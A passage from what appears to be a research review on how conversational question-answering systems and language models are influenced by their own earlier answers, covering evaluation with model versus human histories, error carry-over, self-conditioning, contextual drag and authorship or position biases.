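The human percentages aren't comparable with F1 because judges could accept any correct answer, while F1 gives credit only to answers that resemble the references. The workers also asked more open questions and, with three of the models, many more unanswerable ones, which were easier for the models. A model could still be right more than 80% of the time when the conversation history contained its own answers. But nobody held matching conversations with a gold history, so the human judgments can't show whether accuracy drops when a model's own answers replace the gold ones.

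Human judgments can show whether a test ranks the models correctly. When the conversation history contains the human (gold) answers, GraphFlow scores higher than BERT, but people preferred BERT. ExCorD also scores 2.3 points higher than HAM, although people found them about equal. When the history contains each model's own answers instead, the test ranks the four models in the same order as people did, but it exaggerates ExCorD's lead.

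Much of GraphFlow's large drop came from failing to recognise unanswerable questions. It recognised 59.3% of them with a gold history, but only 33.0% with its own answers in the history. On answerable questions alone, people rated it well above BERT, at 83.2% to 75.9%.

### Questions that no longer fit the conversation

In an own-answer history, the next question may respond to something the model never said. Li and colleagues went through 100 conversations with ExCorD and found that 23% of the prewritten questions had become invalid in this way. There were three kinds:

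| Problem | Share of invalid questions | Human answer | Model's answer | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved coreference | 44.0% | The song "Punch in the Face" | Cannot answer | "How did it fare?" |
| Incoherence | 39.1% | Billy Graham caught mumps | He recuperated in Florida | "Did he retire after his mumps diagnosis?" |
| Correct answer changed | 16.9% | Steve Di Giorgio rejoined the band | Greg Christian had left the band | "What happened following this change in crew?" |

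In the last case, the model could correctly describe what followed Christian's departure and still lose the points, because the reference answer is about Di Giorgio's return.

A question can be invalid even when the model has made no mistake. Among the cases of unresolved coreference, 39.8% followed a wrong answer and 9.5% followed a wrong "cannot answer". In 37.0%, the model had answered an open question correctly but differently from the human, and in 13.6%, the human answer had included an extra detail that the next question referred to.

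The invalid questions, 23% of the total, could in principle explain the whole drop. ExCorD lost 6.5 points on average, so if all of the loss came from those questions, it would have lost an average of about 28 points on them. That is plausible, because people lost far more than that on very short questions when they couldn't see the earlier turns.

Li and colleagues tried to repair the coreference cases automatically. A program worked out what each "it" or "she" referred to, once with the gold history and once with the model's own answers. If the two results had no word in common, the program replaced the expression with the name from the gold history, so "How did it fare?" would become "How did 'Punch in the Face' fare?" In a second version, the researchers replaced the flagged questions with standalone ones that people had written for another dataset.

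| F1 | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, original questions | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Own answers, rewritten questions | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Own answers, human standalone questions | 54.2 | 47.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 |

The largest gain was 0.7 points, but the repair fixed too few invalid questions to show how much they matter. The program found 72% of the invalid questions, and 28% of the questions it flagged were valid. It properly rewrote 68% of those it correctly flagged; one failed rewrite asked whether the police had arrested Phillip Harvey Spector "for doing pulled". At those rates it would have fixed about half of the coreference cases, or a fifth of all invalid questions. It wasn't designed to fix other kinds of invalid question.

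The human-written questions were longer than the usual QuAC question and sometimes included extra details that led the models to answer wrongly. One question was about a cricketer's other notable matches "besides on 9 November 2009", and the model got it wrong after answering the shorter version correctly.

Rewriting brought the test closer to human judgment for most pairs of models, but every automatic method matched people's choice of the better model on fewer than 70% of the passages.

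### Leaving out doubtful answers

*Realistic Conversational Question Answering with Answer Selection based on Calibrated Confidence* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2023) proposed AS-ConvQA, which removes an earlier answer from the history if the model was unsure of it. One version uses the probability the model gave its answer. Another runs the model several times with random parts switched off and measures how widely the probabilities spread over possible answers. Both versions keep the earlier questions in the history.

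Their comparison also bears on the cause of the drop, because they trained a separate model for each kind of history. Each was tested on the kind it knew, which should remove much of the exposure bias. These are the F1 scores with BERT:

| Earlier answers in the history | QuAC | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 59.9 | 72.8 |
| None | 55.4 | 70.8 |
| All of the model's own | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| The model's own, without uncertain ones | 57.4 | 72.1 |

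A model with no earlier answers in its input can't carry anything over from them, yet it did almost as badly as the model with all of its own. The loss from having no earlier answers is therefore almost as large as the gap between the first and third rows. The last row is higher than the third, so wrong answers did some harm, which the useful ones roughly offset. In a related task where the system also has to search for the right text, *Open-Domain Conversational Question Answering with Historical Answers* (2022) reports that a system's own answers help more clearly, and that human answers help further on most measures.

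In one of Jeong and colleagues' examples, a user asks what made a Studio Ghibli animated film so successful. The model misreads the question and answers with the big break of the film's composer. The user then asks what else the studio released. The model names the same film again if the mistaken answer is in its history, but correctly names two later films without it.

In another example, a user asked what else the pop group Girls Aloud had done. The model correctly gave their autobiography, but the filter removed that answer from the input as too uncertain. When the user again asked what else they had done, the model gave the autobiography again. It can't have copied its earlier answer, because that answer was no longer in the input. A test for carry-over therefore also has to check how the model answers without its earlier answer.

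In the observatory case, filtering by confidence would leave "Marta Lind" in the history if the model had confidently misread the passage.

### What the drop shows about carry-over

The drop shows that these systems answered worse when their own answers replaced human ones, and that standard scores had not revealed this. It doesn't show how often they took a wrong fact from an earlier answer, because F1 shows that a later answer was wrong but not whether it repeated an earlier error. Lost referents, misleading locations, exposure bias and invalid questions would all lower the score even if the systems never repeated an error.

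The drop also doesn't set an upper limit on carry-over. QuAC questioners were trying to learn something new at each turn, and Siblini and colleagues found that only 5.7% of the answer words overlapped with earlier answers, so a model has few chances to repeat itself. It has many more when a user rephrases a question or asks for a calculation based on an earlier answer. Carry-over could be common in those conversations even if it barely affects QuAC scores.

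Unlike chat models, these systems can't repeat a claim whose words the passage doesn't contain, because they must select their answers from the passage. They can still choose the wrong sentence. Better earlier answers do help at least one newer language model. In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) improved the model's final answers by replacing its earlier ones with human-checked versions, although their questions came without a passage.

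### Asking new questions during the test

Another way to deal with invalid questions is to write new ones during the conversation. Li, Zou and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for this in *Interview Evaluation*. If the tested model answers a prewritten question correctly, the test moves to the next one. If not, ChatGPT receives the conversation, the wrong answer and the right one, and asks a new question with a hint that shouldn't reveal the answer. It can do this up to three times.

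They first confirmed the earlier results. On a sample of QuAC, the same four models lost between 6.6 and 14.4 F1 points when their own answers replaced the human ones. On CoQA, BERT lost 8.0 points and GraphFlow lost 13.3.

The interview adds measures of recovery. One is the share of prewritten questions that the model still fails after the hints:

$$\text{persistent failure rate} = \frac{N_f}{N_s + N_f}$$

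Here N_f is the number of questions that end in failure and N_s the number that end in success. When the history contained the models' own answers and the hints, this rate on QuAC ranged from 16.0% for ExCorD to 21.6% for GraphFlow. Another measure covers answerable questions that the models had wrongly declined to answer. With hints, the models answered between 55% and 64% of these correctly, so they had often failed to find an answer that was in the passage.

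*Interview Evaluation* reports that its results match human judgments closely when the conversation history contains gold answers, but only weakly when it contains the models' own. This finding is doubtful because it rests on four models, and the failure rates listed for own answers rank those four in the same order as the human judgments. The paper attributes the close match to the human evaluation also using gold histories, but the people in that evaluation had talked to models that were using their own earlier answers.

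The scoring also has a weakness, because the program counts an answer as correct only if its F1 passes a threshold. It failed a model that named two of the four coaches with winning records against the American football coach Don Shula, although the question was only whether Shula had lost to any.

The interviewer also differs from a real user because it has the right answer, so it immediately steers the model away from every error that the scoring catches. The user in the observatory example would have missed the error and gone on to ask where the last director had trained.

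## How far language models follow their own earlier answers

When a system's own answers replaced the human ones on CoQA and QuAC, several things changed at once, and some of the questions stopped making sense. A cleaner experiment keeps every user message the same, changes only the model's earlier replies, and has the model answer again. In the observatory conversation, an experimenter could replace "Marta Lind" with a *neutral reply* such as "Acknowledged" and ask again how long the last director served. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier reply was affecting them.

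### False facts repeated in real conversations

Huang and colleagues use the term *context pollution* for cases where a model relies too heavily on its earlier replies, so that an error or a habit of style spreads to later turns. They looked for it in 150 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 wrote 729 replies for these conversations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each one, with instructions to flag only clearly harmful influence and ignore normal continuity. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%) across 59 conversations.

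For the three most common kinds, the researchers then replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. They took the text from Wikipedia, or from random Python files for coding problems.

| What the flagged reply did | Replies flagged | Still flagged with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an earlier reply instead of the user's new instruction | 39 | 0 |
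| Reused faulty code | 30 | 0 |
| Repeated a false fact | 27 | 0 |
| Repeated a pattern of reasoning or style | 6 | Not tested |
| Misused an earlier formula | 1 | Not tested |

The categories add up to 103, one short of the stated total.

The 27 repeated false facts are the closest match to carry-over, and they make up 3.7% of all replies. The chance that a model repeats a mistake it has already made could be far higher, because most turns probably followed no false statement or gave no occasion to repeat one. Huang and colleagues don't count the turns where a model could have repeated an earlier error. The judge also labeled facts as false without reference answers, though the researchers checked a subset of its decisions by hand.

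One example, from the smaller model Qwen3, is close to document question answering. A user asked for a research paper on novels with child narrators, and the model's list included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. The user then pasted in an essay that mentioned neither book and asked for an abstract of it. The model named both books in the abstract as key texts. When the researchers removed the model's earlier replies, neither book appeared in the abstract, so the model had taken them from its previous answer even though it had the essay to work from.

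Another example is less convincing. A user gave GPT-5.2 a link to an economics paper and asked for a summary, and the model credited the paper to three economists who hadn't written it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the names came from work the model had probably drawn on in an earlier reply. But the model could equally have recalled the names from training, since it had only the link, not the text.

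All 96 retested cases cleared in the filler test, but Huang and colleagues don't report an important control, which is rerunning the flagged turns with the original history. A model's replies vary from one run to the next, so some of the 96 would have cleared even with that history. Chance is unlikely to explain all of them, though. Even if the original flags had been pure noise, the judge would have flagged new replies at its usual rate for these three categories, about 13%, so around 13 of the 96 would still have been flagged.

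A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't specify whether the judge was shown the original replies or the filler on the rerun. The judge checks for harmful influence from the earlier replies it is shown. If it was shown the filler, there was no earlier false fact for the new reply to match, so a result near zero was almost guaranteed. GPT-5.2 could have made the same false claim again from memory without the judge flagging it.

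The filler wasn't neutral either. In one rerun GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". A model may well respond differently to obvious nonsense in its earlier turns than to a plausible mistake like "Marta Lind". The test is good evidence that the content of earlier replies matters, and not just their length, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

### Neutral replies in tasks revealed piece by piece

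In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues ran a larger experiment with tasks that a program can score. They borrowed the format from Laban and colleagues, who cut complete instructions into pieces called shards. The model receives either the whole instruction at once or one shard per turn. When it receives shards, it replies to each one, and only its last reply counts.

Huang and colleagues report that all 15 models Laban and colleagues tested did substantially worse with shards. The main explanation was that models guessed at missing information and attempted a final answer too early. Those attempts then stayed in the history.

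Huang and colleagues give an example of what can follow, from Qwen3-4B. The user mentions an 80-foot tree, and the model, without being asked, invents a diameter of 10 inches and works out a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. The user adds that John can use 80% of the tree, that he cuts it into 4-foot logs, that each log makes five planks and that each plank sells for $1.20. The model carries its volume through every step:

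$$44.2 \rightarrow 35.4 \rightarrow 16.3 \text{ logs} \rightarrow 81.5 \text{ planks} \rightarrow \$97.80$$

The right answer is $96, from 16 logs and 80 planks. The model made a small arithmetic mistake at the start when it calculated the cylinder's volume, which should have been about 43.6 cubic feet and led to 16 logs. It never recalculated the volume, even when it arrived at 16.3 logs. Huang and colleagues blame the diameter the model invented, but that would have cancelled out, since the model later divides by the volume of a log of the same width.

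Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B on 627 instructions of six kinds: calls to software functions, programming, database queries, school mathematics, descriptions of tables and summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, sharding lowered the models' scores by between 0.137 (Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen).

That loss could come from the models' earlier replies or from receiving the user's information in pieces. To separate the two, the researchers took the finished sharded conversations, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", left the user messages unchanged, and had the same model write the last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041) is unlikely to be zero, but it recovers only about a seventh of what the models lost to sharding.

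The neutral replies also made the history much shorter, which could have helped by itself. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each neutral reply had as many words as the original. They had chosen the conversations for this comparison in advance, and 264 of them gave usable results:

| Replacement for the earlier replies | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One "Acknowledged" | +0.069 | 0.024 to 0.115 |
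| "Acknowledged" repeated to the original length | +0.068 | 0.027 to 0.110 |

The gain is the same either way, so a shorter history doesn't explain it. Both gains are larger than the 0.027 in the full set, but the subset is small and the intervals include that figure. The control accounts for length but not for every other difference between the two histories, because a long run of one repeated word is unusual in a conversation.

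### How a small average can hide large effects

An average gain of 0.027 could mean that earlier replies barely matter. It could also mean that they matter a great deal, in both directions. For the four kinds of task that a model either passes or fails, Li and colleagues' counts separate these possibilities. Of 595 conversations that had originally failed, 303 succeeded with neutral replies. Of 1,329 that had succeeded, 195 failed. The average change for these tasks is

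$$\frac{303 - 195}{595 + 1329} = 0.056$$

The result changed in 498 conversations, about a quarter of the total, and most of the changes cancelled out.

The effect also varies between models and between tasks. Replacing a model's earlier replies with neutral ones raised scores on function calls by 0.223 but lowered scores on programming by 0.133, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful to build on. Four of the models gained on average, while DeepSeek lost 0.149.

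To find out which replies matter, Li and colleagues developed *Turn Surgery*. It replaces one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", keeps everything before it unchanged, and has the model regenerate all its later replies to the recorded user messages. The researchers applied it to 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse when given the instruction in shards than when given it in full. Replacing each earlier reply separately gave 1,440 usable results, about six per conversation.

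When results are averaged within each conversation first, 57.6% of the edits left the final score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. The average gain was 0.148. At least one edit helped in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), and more than one helped in 100 of those. On the pass-or-fail tasks, a single edit could turn failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations (48.4%). The age of the reply made almost no difference.

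Suppose a user asks twenty questions about a passage about an observatory. The model wrongly answers "Marta Lind" to the first, and only one later question depends on that answer. Removing the wrong answer from the conversation might correct the later reply and leave the others unchanged. Accuracy over the twenty questions would then rise by only 0.05, although a user who needed that reply would get a correct answer instead of a wrong one.

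However, the Turn Surgery figures are probably too high, for a reason that also applied to Huang and colleagues' filler test. Li and colleagues selected conversations that had gone badly. Some had gone badly by chance and would have gone better on a second attempt without any edit, but the researchers report no unedited reruns. The models' output varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make it repeatable. When the researchers reran 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times.

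Counting conversations with at least one helpful edit gives chance more opportunities to produce a success, because every edit is another attempt. If rerunning a failed conversation without edits succeeded one time in ten, six independent reruns would succeed at least once in 47% of conversations, close to the 48.4% that Li and colleagues found. The 48.4% therefore can't be read as the share of failures caused by a single earlier reply, though the edits may still have had an effect, since the real success rate of plain reruns is unknown.

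The average of 0.027 is more reliable than the separate counts behind it, because it covers both successes and failures, so chance effects should cancel out. Some of the 303 rescued conversations and some of the 195 spoiled ones would have changed anyway.

### Wrong totals that lead to new mistakes

An earlier error can also do harm without the model repeating it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model has to add its number to a running total and report the result:

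$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t]$$

Here S_t is the total after turn t, k_t is the word given at that turn, and D[k_t] is its number in the dictionary. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7. The dictionary stays in the context throughout, so this experiment has a source text.

Individual steps are easy, and all but the smallest models got the first one right almost every time. But accuracy on single steps fell as the conversation went on. To test whether the conversation's length or the errors in it caused the drop, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories of the model's earlier answers, with a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

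The smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the history had no errors, which is an effect of length. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were close to perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but wrong totals still lowered their accuracy. The researchers suggest this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

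The models became less accurate at looking up and adding the next number. Carrying over a wrong total can't explain the drop, because a step counts as correct if the model updates the previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. If the history wrongly gives 60 after "coach", for example, then −4 is a correct reply to "doubt", because 60 − 64 = −4. In the observatory conversation, the equivalent would be a model becoming more likely to misread the passage on a new, unrelated question after giving several wrong answers.

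The effect disappeared with Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where the model writes out reasoning before it answers. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer to earlier answers, which suggests the models added up the numbers from scratch. That would be re-grounding, with the dictionary as the passage. This interpretation doesn't fit the scoring rule well, though, because a model that recounts correctly after a wrong total hasn't correctly updated that total.

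Telling Gemma3 models to think step by step did not stop them from doing worse as errors accumulated. They differed from the Qwen3 models in two ways, either of which could account for the result. First, the Qwen3 models had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason towards a correct answer. Second, the Qwen3 models' earlier reasoning was left out of the history. The Gemma3 models stopped reasoning unless the history included reasoning, so the researchers had to add made-up reasoning that contained the errors.

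### Recognised errors that still do harm

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that wrong answers can mislead reasoning models too. They chose mathematics, science, code and puzzle problems that good models solved only some of the time. They tested 11 models, first with the problem alone and then with one or two wrong solutions added. They told the models to check each added solution, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a correct one.

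Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower when given a wrong draft, but the strongest ones lost much less. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on one set of competition problems, and on another it scored about a point higher with the wrong draft.

The researchers then asked whether it helped to know that the draft was wrong. In one version the prompt announced this repeatedly. In another analysis they kept only the answers in which the model itself had declared the draft incorrect. These are the percentages correct on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament:

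| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Wrong draft, model recognised the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 33.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1 | 54.2 | 59.2 | 72.1 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 51.4 |

Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly rejected the draft, it solved far fewer problems than it did without one. The other four models in the table did at least as well as they had with no draft. On a set of graduate-level science questions, both GPT-OSS models did worse after recognising the error, while Nemotron-32B did about the same. So an error can still harm a model's performance after the model has identified it, but this depends heavily on the model and the task.

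The last column also makes the models look better than they are. Models spot errors more easily in problems they understand, so filtering for recognised errors favours problems they were likely to solve anyway. This selection may explain some or all of the Nemotron models' gains. It also makes GPT-OSS-20B's loss more notable, since the loss appears despite the favourable selection.

A rejected answer can still harm a model's next attempt. Cheng and colleagues studied the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the joints, and the researchers counted how many changes it takes to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it, even when the prompt had labelled the draft as wrong.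 The models kept part of the draft's structure without copying the answer.

Something similar could happen with the observatory. A model asked how many years the last director served might reject its earlier answer of "29 years" because the last director was Erik, but still count from 1921, the starting year in the rejected calculation.

The drafts in these tests were in the user's message and often came from other models, so the tests don't show how a model treats its own earlier turns. Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing this by having GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own previous attempt, whether that attempt was right or wrong. Its accuracy declined from round to round, but rose when it instead solved each problem several times from scratch and took the most common answer.

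### Why reasoning helped with one task and not the other

Sinha and colleagues found that a history full of errors did not affect thinking models, but Cheng and colleagues found that a single error made them less accurate. On one of the competition sets, a wrong draft lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65% to about 41%. Both studies tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode, so the difference must come from the tasks rather than the choice of models.

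The most important difference is probably how hard it is to start again. A model can replace a doubtful running total by a known procedure, looking up the words and adding the numbers. A doubtful draft solution to a competition problem is harder to replace, because the model has to find another way to solve the problem and may not succeed, which leaves the draft as the most developed idea available.

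The errors also came in different forms. In the running-total task, an earlier answer was only a number, so the model could reuse nothing else from it. Cheng and colleagues' drafts were complete written solutions, and most of their steps may have been sound. Such a draft gives a model more to follow, and a model that has found one mistake may not have found every choice that led to it.

The prompts also differed. Cheng and colleagues required the model to check the draft and allowed it to reuse good ideas, so it was bound to attend to the wrong solution. In the other experiment, nothing directed the model to its earlier totals. This difference in prompts seems to explain only part of the loss. When Cheng and colleagues dropped the instruction to check the draft, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 48.5% to 53.0% on the tournament problems and GPT-OSS-20B from 20.5% to 42.3%, but both stayed well below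 their scores with no draft. Dropping the permission to reuse ideas didn't make answers to the Game of 24 noticeably less like the draft.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we can only guess at their relative importance. If the difficulty of starting again matters most, then a simple question about a passage should resemble the running total, because finding the sentence about Erik takes no ingenuity. A question about whether a contract clause covers a particular case is more like the competition problems, especially if the model's earlier answer argued plausibly for the wrong reading.

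### What carries over to a passage

The four sets of experiments differ in how much source material the model had, and in where the earlier answers stood:

| Experiment | Source material in context | Position of the earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, real conversations | In some conversations | Model's turns |
| Li and colleagues, sharded tasks | In some tasks, such as tables to describe or texts to summarise | Model's turns |
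| Sinha and colleagues, running totals | A dictionary, throughout | Model's turns |
| Cheng and colleagues, wrong drafts | Only the problem itself | User's message |

None of these studies planted a wrong answer about a passage and then asked a question that the passage answers. The closest is the abstract with the two misplaced novels, which is a single example from a small model.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that the average effect may be modest when the model works from supplied material. Of the six kinds of task, summarization had the smallest drop in performance when the instruction arrived in pieces. For descriptions of tables, replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral ones of the same length changed the score by −0.022, with an interval that includes zero. But in these tasks the model produces one finished text, which is scored for overall quality, so a single wrong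 name carried over from an earlier draft would barely affect the score.

Sharding also causes errors because the model often guesses in its early replies, before it has the information it needs. When a user pastes in the whole document at the start, the model has that information from the first turn, so its earlier answers should be wrong less often. When they are wrong, the model has misread the document and may misread it again.

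Neutral replies are also harder to use when a question refers back to an earlier answer. The user messages that Li and colleagues recorded mostly add information to a task, and they still make sense after "Acknowledged". "Where had that person trained?" does not, because the reply no longer identifies the person. The model's answer could then change because the false claim is gone or because the model can't tell who the question is about. The method works better with questions that make sense on their own, such as "Who was the last director?"

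Running totals offer the most encouraging comparison, because the source was always available and thinking models apparently went back to it. When Sinha and colleagues asked models only to report the number for each word, without keeping a total, the models stayed almost perfectly accurate over many turns. The ability to look up a fact in the context therefore does not decline over a long exchange, at least when the earlier answers are mostly right and the question names exactly what to look up.

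A passage may be a harder test than the running-total task in one respect. In the running-total task, the model always needs a new lookup to produce the next word, so it can't reuse an earlier answer. When a user rephrases a question about the observatory, the model can copy what looks like a finished answer from the history, which takes less work than reading the passage again.

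## How authorship and contrary evidence affect an earlier answer

A model that answers "Marta Lind" a second time may be giving the name extra weight because the earlier answer was its own, or it may be repeating a name in its context regardless of who wrote it. Attributing the earlier answer to another speaker should make the model less likely to repeat it if authorship matters, but should have no effect if only the name's presence matters.

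### The same answer, visible or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, had models choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then sent a second message offering them a chance to change their answer. The first answer stayed in the model's earlier turn in half of the trials, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx" and told the model so. The second message also included advice from a fictional second language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blanked out, which the researchers call neutral advice.

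These are the shares of answers that Gemma 3 12B changed, over 2,000 questions in each condition:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | About 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing | Near 0% | 0% |
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.) Neutral advice gave the model no new information about the city. The model still changed about one in eight of its first answers when they were hidden, because its replies vary at random and with small changes in wording. It changed none when they were visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*, psychologists' term for people's tendency to favour an option because they have already chosen it.

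The bias also affected the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probability it gave each option, rescaled to match how often it was right. Showing the model its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. A person who remembers a decision but has forgotten the reasons could reasonably rely on it in this way, but a model answering questions about a document has less reason to, because it can still consult the passage in its context.

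The researchers then tested three simpler explanations, one of which is that the model just copies its old answer without reconsidering the question. They asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question it always gets right, and planted the wrong answer in its earlier turn. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it wasn't just copying. But it kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Some of those cases may be due to the fictitious adviser, whose advice also varied in this experiment.

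Another possible explanation is that text in the context outweighs anything the model recalls from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. The model changed 17.2% of its answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden, a gap similar to the earlier one. This experiment is the most like a conversation about a passage, and it suggests that having the source available doesn't remove the bias. However, the model was right only 76% of the time even with the list in the prompt, so a model that can easily find the sentence about Erik may be less likely to keep "Marta Lind" as its answer.

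In the last control, the researchers told Gemma 3 12B that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size. Gemma changed 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones, so the bias had disappeared. For this model, a visible answer seems to have this effect only when it is attributed to the model itself. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers in the main experiment, but all these models are well behind current ones.

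### One position credited to different speakers

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, varied the credited speaker more systematically, using 78 moral dilemmas. Each of eight models first rated a dilemma on a seven-point scale. The researchers then presented it again with a sentence crediting a different rating, one the model had not preferred, to the model itself, to the user or to another AI. They counted the model as adopting that rating if it now gave it a higher probability than its original choice. These are the adoption rates for the three older models:

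| Model | Credited to the model | Credited to the user | Credited to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

The effect was much weaker in the five newer models. When the sentence presented the rating as the model's own previous answer, adoption ranged from 12% for GPT-5.4 to 42% for Qwen-3.7-Max. Crediting the rating to another AI instead changed adoption by 5 to 27 percentage points.

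Wang and Koch varied the wording of the sentence "Note that your previous answer was X" on 20 of the dilemmas to see which words mattered. GPT-4o adopted the rating 80.6% of the time with the full wording, 13.3% without "your" and 24.2% without "Note that". For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone raised adoption from 10.0% to 35.8%. GPT-5.4 responded about the same way to every version.

In this experiment, the model's supposed earlier answer appeared only in a line of the prompt, not in an earlier turn, so a claim of authorship can be enough to influence the model. The dilemmas have no correct answer, so nothing in the prompt could disprove the false rating the way a passage can disprove a wrong answer.

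A newer model, Claude Opus 5, provides a direct counterexample in the task used by *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026). An unsupported claim in the model's own earlier turn had no more effect than no claim at all, and the model nearly always declined to answer. When the final user message presented a false record as material for the task, the model adopted the false code every time, though the paper notes that it may simply have been following the task's instructions.

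### The speaker's role and the place in the context

An answer in a real conversation sits in a turn that the software marks as the model's. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, tested whether that mark matters when the user and the model have said equally much. In their conversations, the two take turns assigning different values to the same things. The user might say that the ball is red and the model that it is blue. Then the user asks what colour the ball is. Each speaker comes last equally often, so a general preference for the latest statement cancels out. The score is

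$$\text{bias} = \frac{N_{\text{user}} - N_{\text{assistant}}}{N_{\text{user}} + N_{\text{assistant}}}$$

where the two counts are the replies that match the user's value and the model's own. A score of 1 means that the model always sides with the user, and −1 that it always sides with itself.

Among the 52 models, most of those trained to follow instructions sided strongly with the user. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to 0.8, meaning they gave the user's value about nine times in ten. Reasoning models and base models, which have had no training as assistants, were close to neutral. Pan and colleagues also trained two small models further and found that training on data about which replies people prefer increased the bias towards the user, while training on written-out reasoning reduced it.

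GPT-4o keeps its own answer in one experiment and gives it up in another. These results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Kumaran and colleagues compared an answer the model could see with one it couldn't, while Pan and colleagues compared the model's statement with a conflicting one from the user.

In document question answering, the passage usually arrives in a user message, so a bias towards the user should favour the passage over the model's earlier answer. But a model could treat an article the user pasted differently from a claim the user makes, so the bias may not have this effect.

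The passage and the earlier answer also differ in position, since the answer comes later and in a separate message. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these factors for conflicting instructions, such as two naming styles for the same file. They kept each instruction's wording fixed and changed only its position, the role of the message that carried it, or the label naming its source. They scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

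The order of two conflicting lines had a large effect on which one the models followed, and the direction of the effect depended on whether the lines shared a message. The models followed the first line 72% to 95% of the time when both lines were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. In a broader test with messages from the user, tools and saved notes, Qwen 3 models followed the later line 69% to 89% of the time, while the two gpt-oss models did so only 51% to 58% of the time.

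Message role also mattered. In tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, an operator's policy prevailed less often when it was in the system message, which is meant to have the highest authority, than when it was labelled text in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. Role may not be the only cause, because the system message also contains the descriptions of the available tools.

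If models treat conflicting facts the way they treat conflicting instructions, some would favour "Marta Lind" over the passage just because it came later, whoever wrote it. This is a guess, because Laddha and colleagues didn't test facts or put any of the competing instructions in the model's own turn. Position also can't be the whole explanation, because the bias disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues kept the answer visible but attributed it to another model.

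### A document that contradicts the answer

A passage supplied after the model answers comes later in the context than that answer, and it gives the model a definite reason to reconsider. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, then tested how often they accepted a short document naming a wrong answer. In the document-only condition, the model saw only the document and the question. In the other, the model's original answer appeared as its earlier turn, and the next user message read "New source disagrees", followed by the same document and question.

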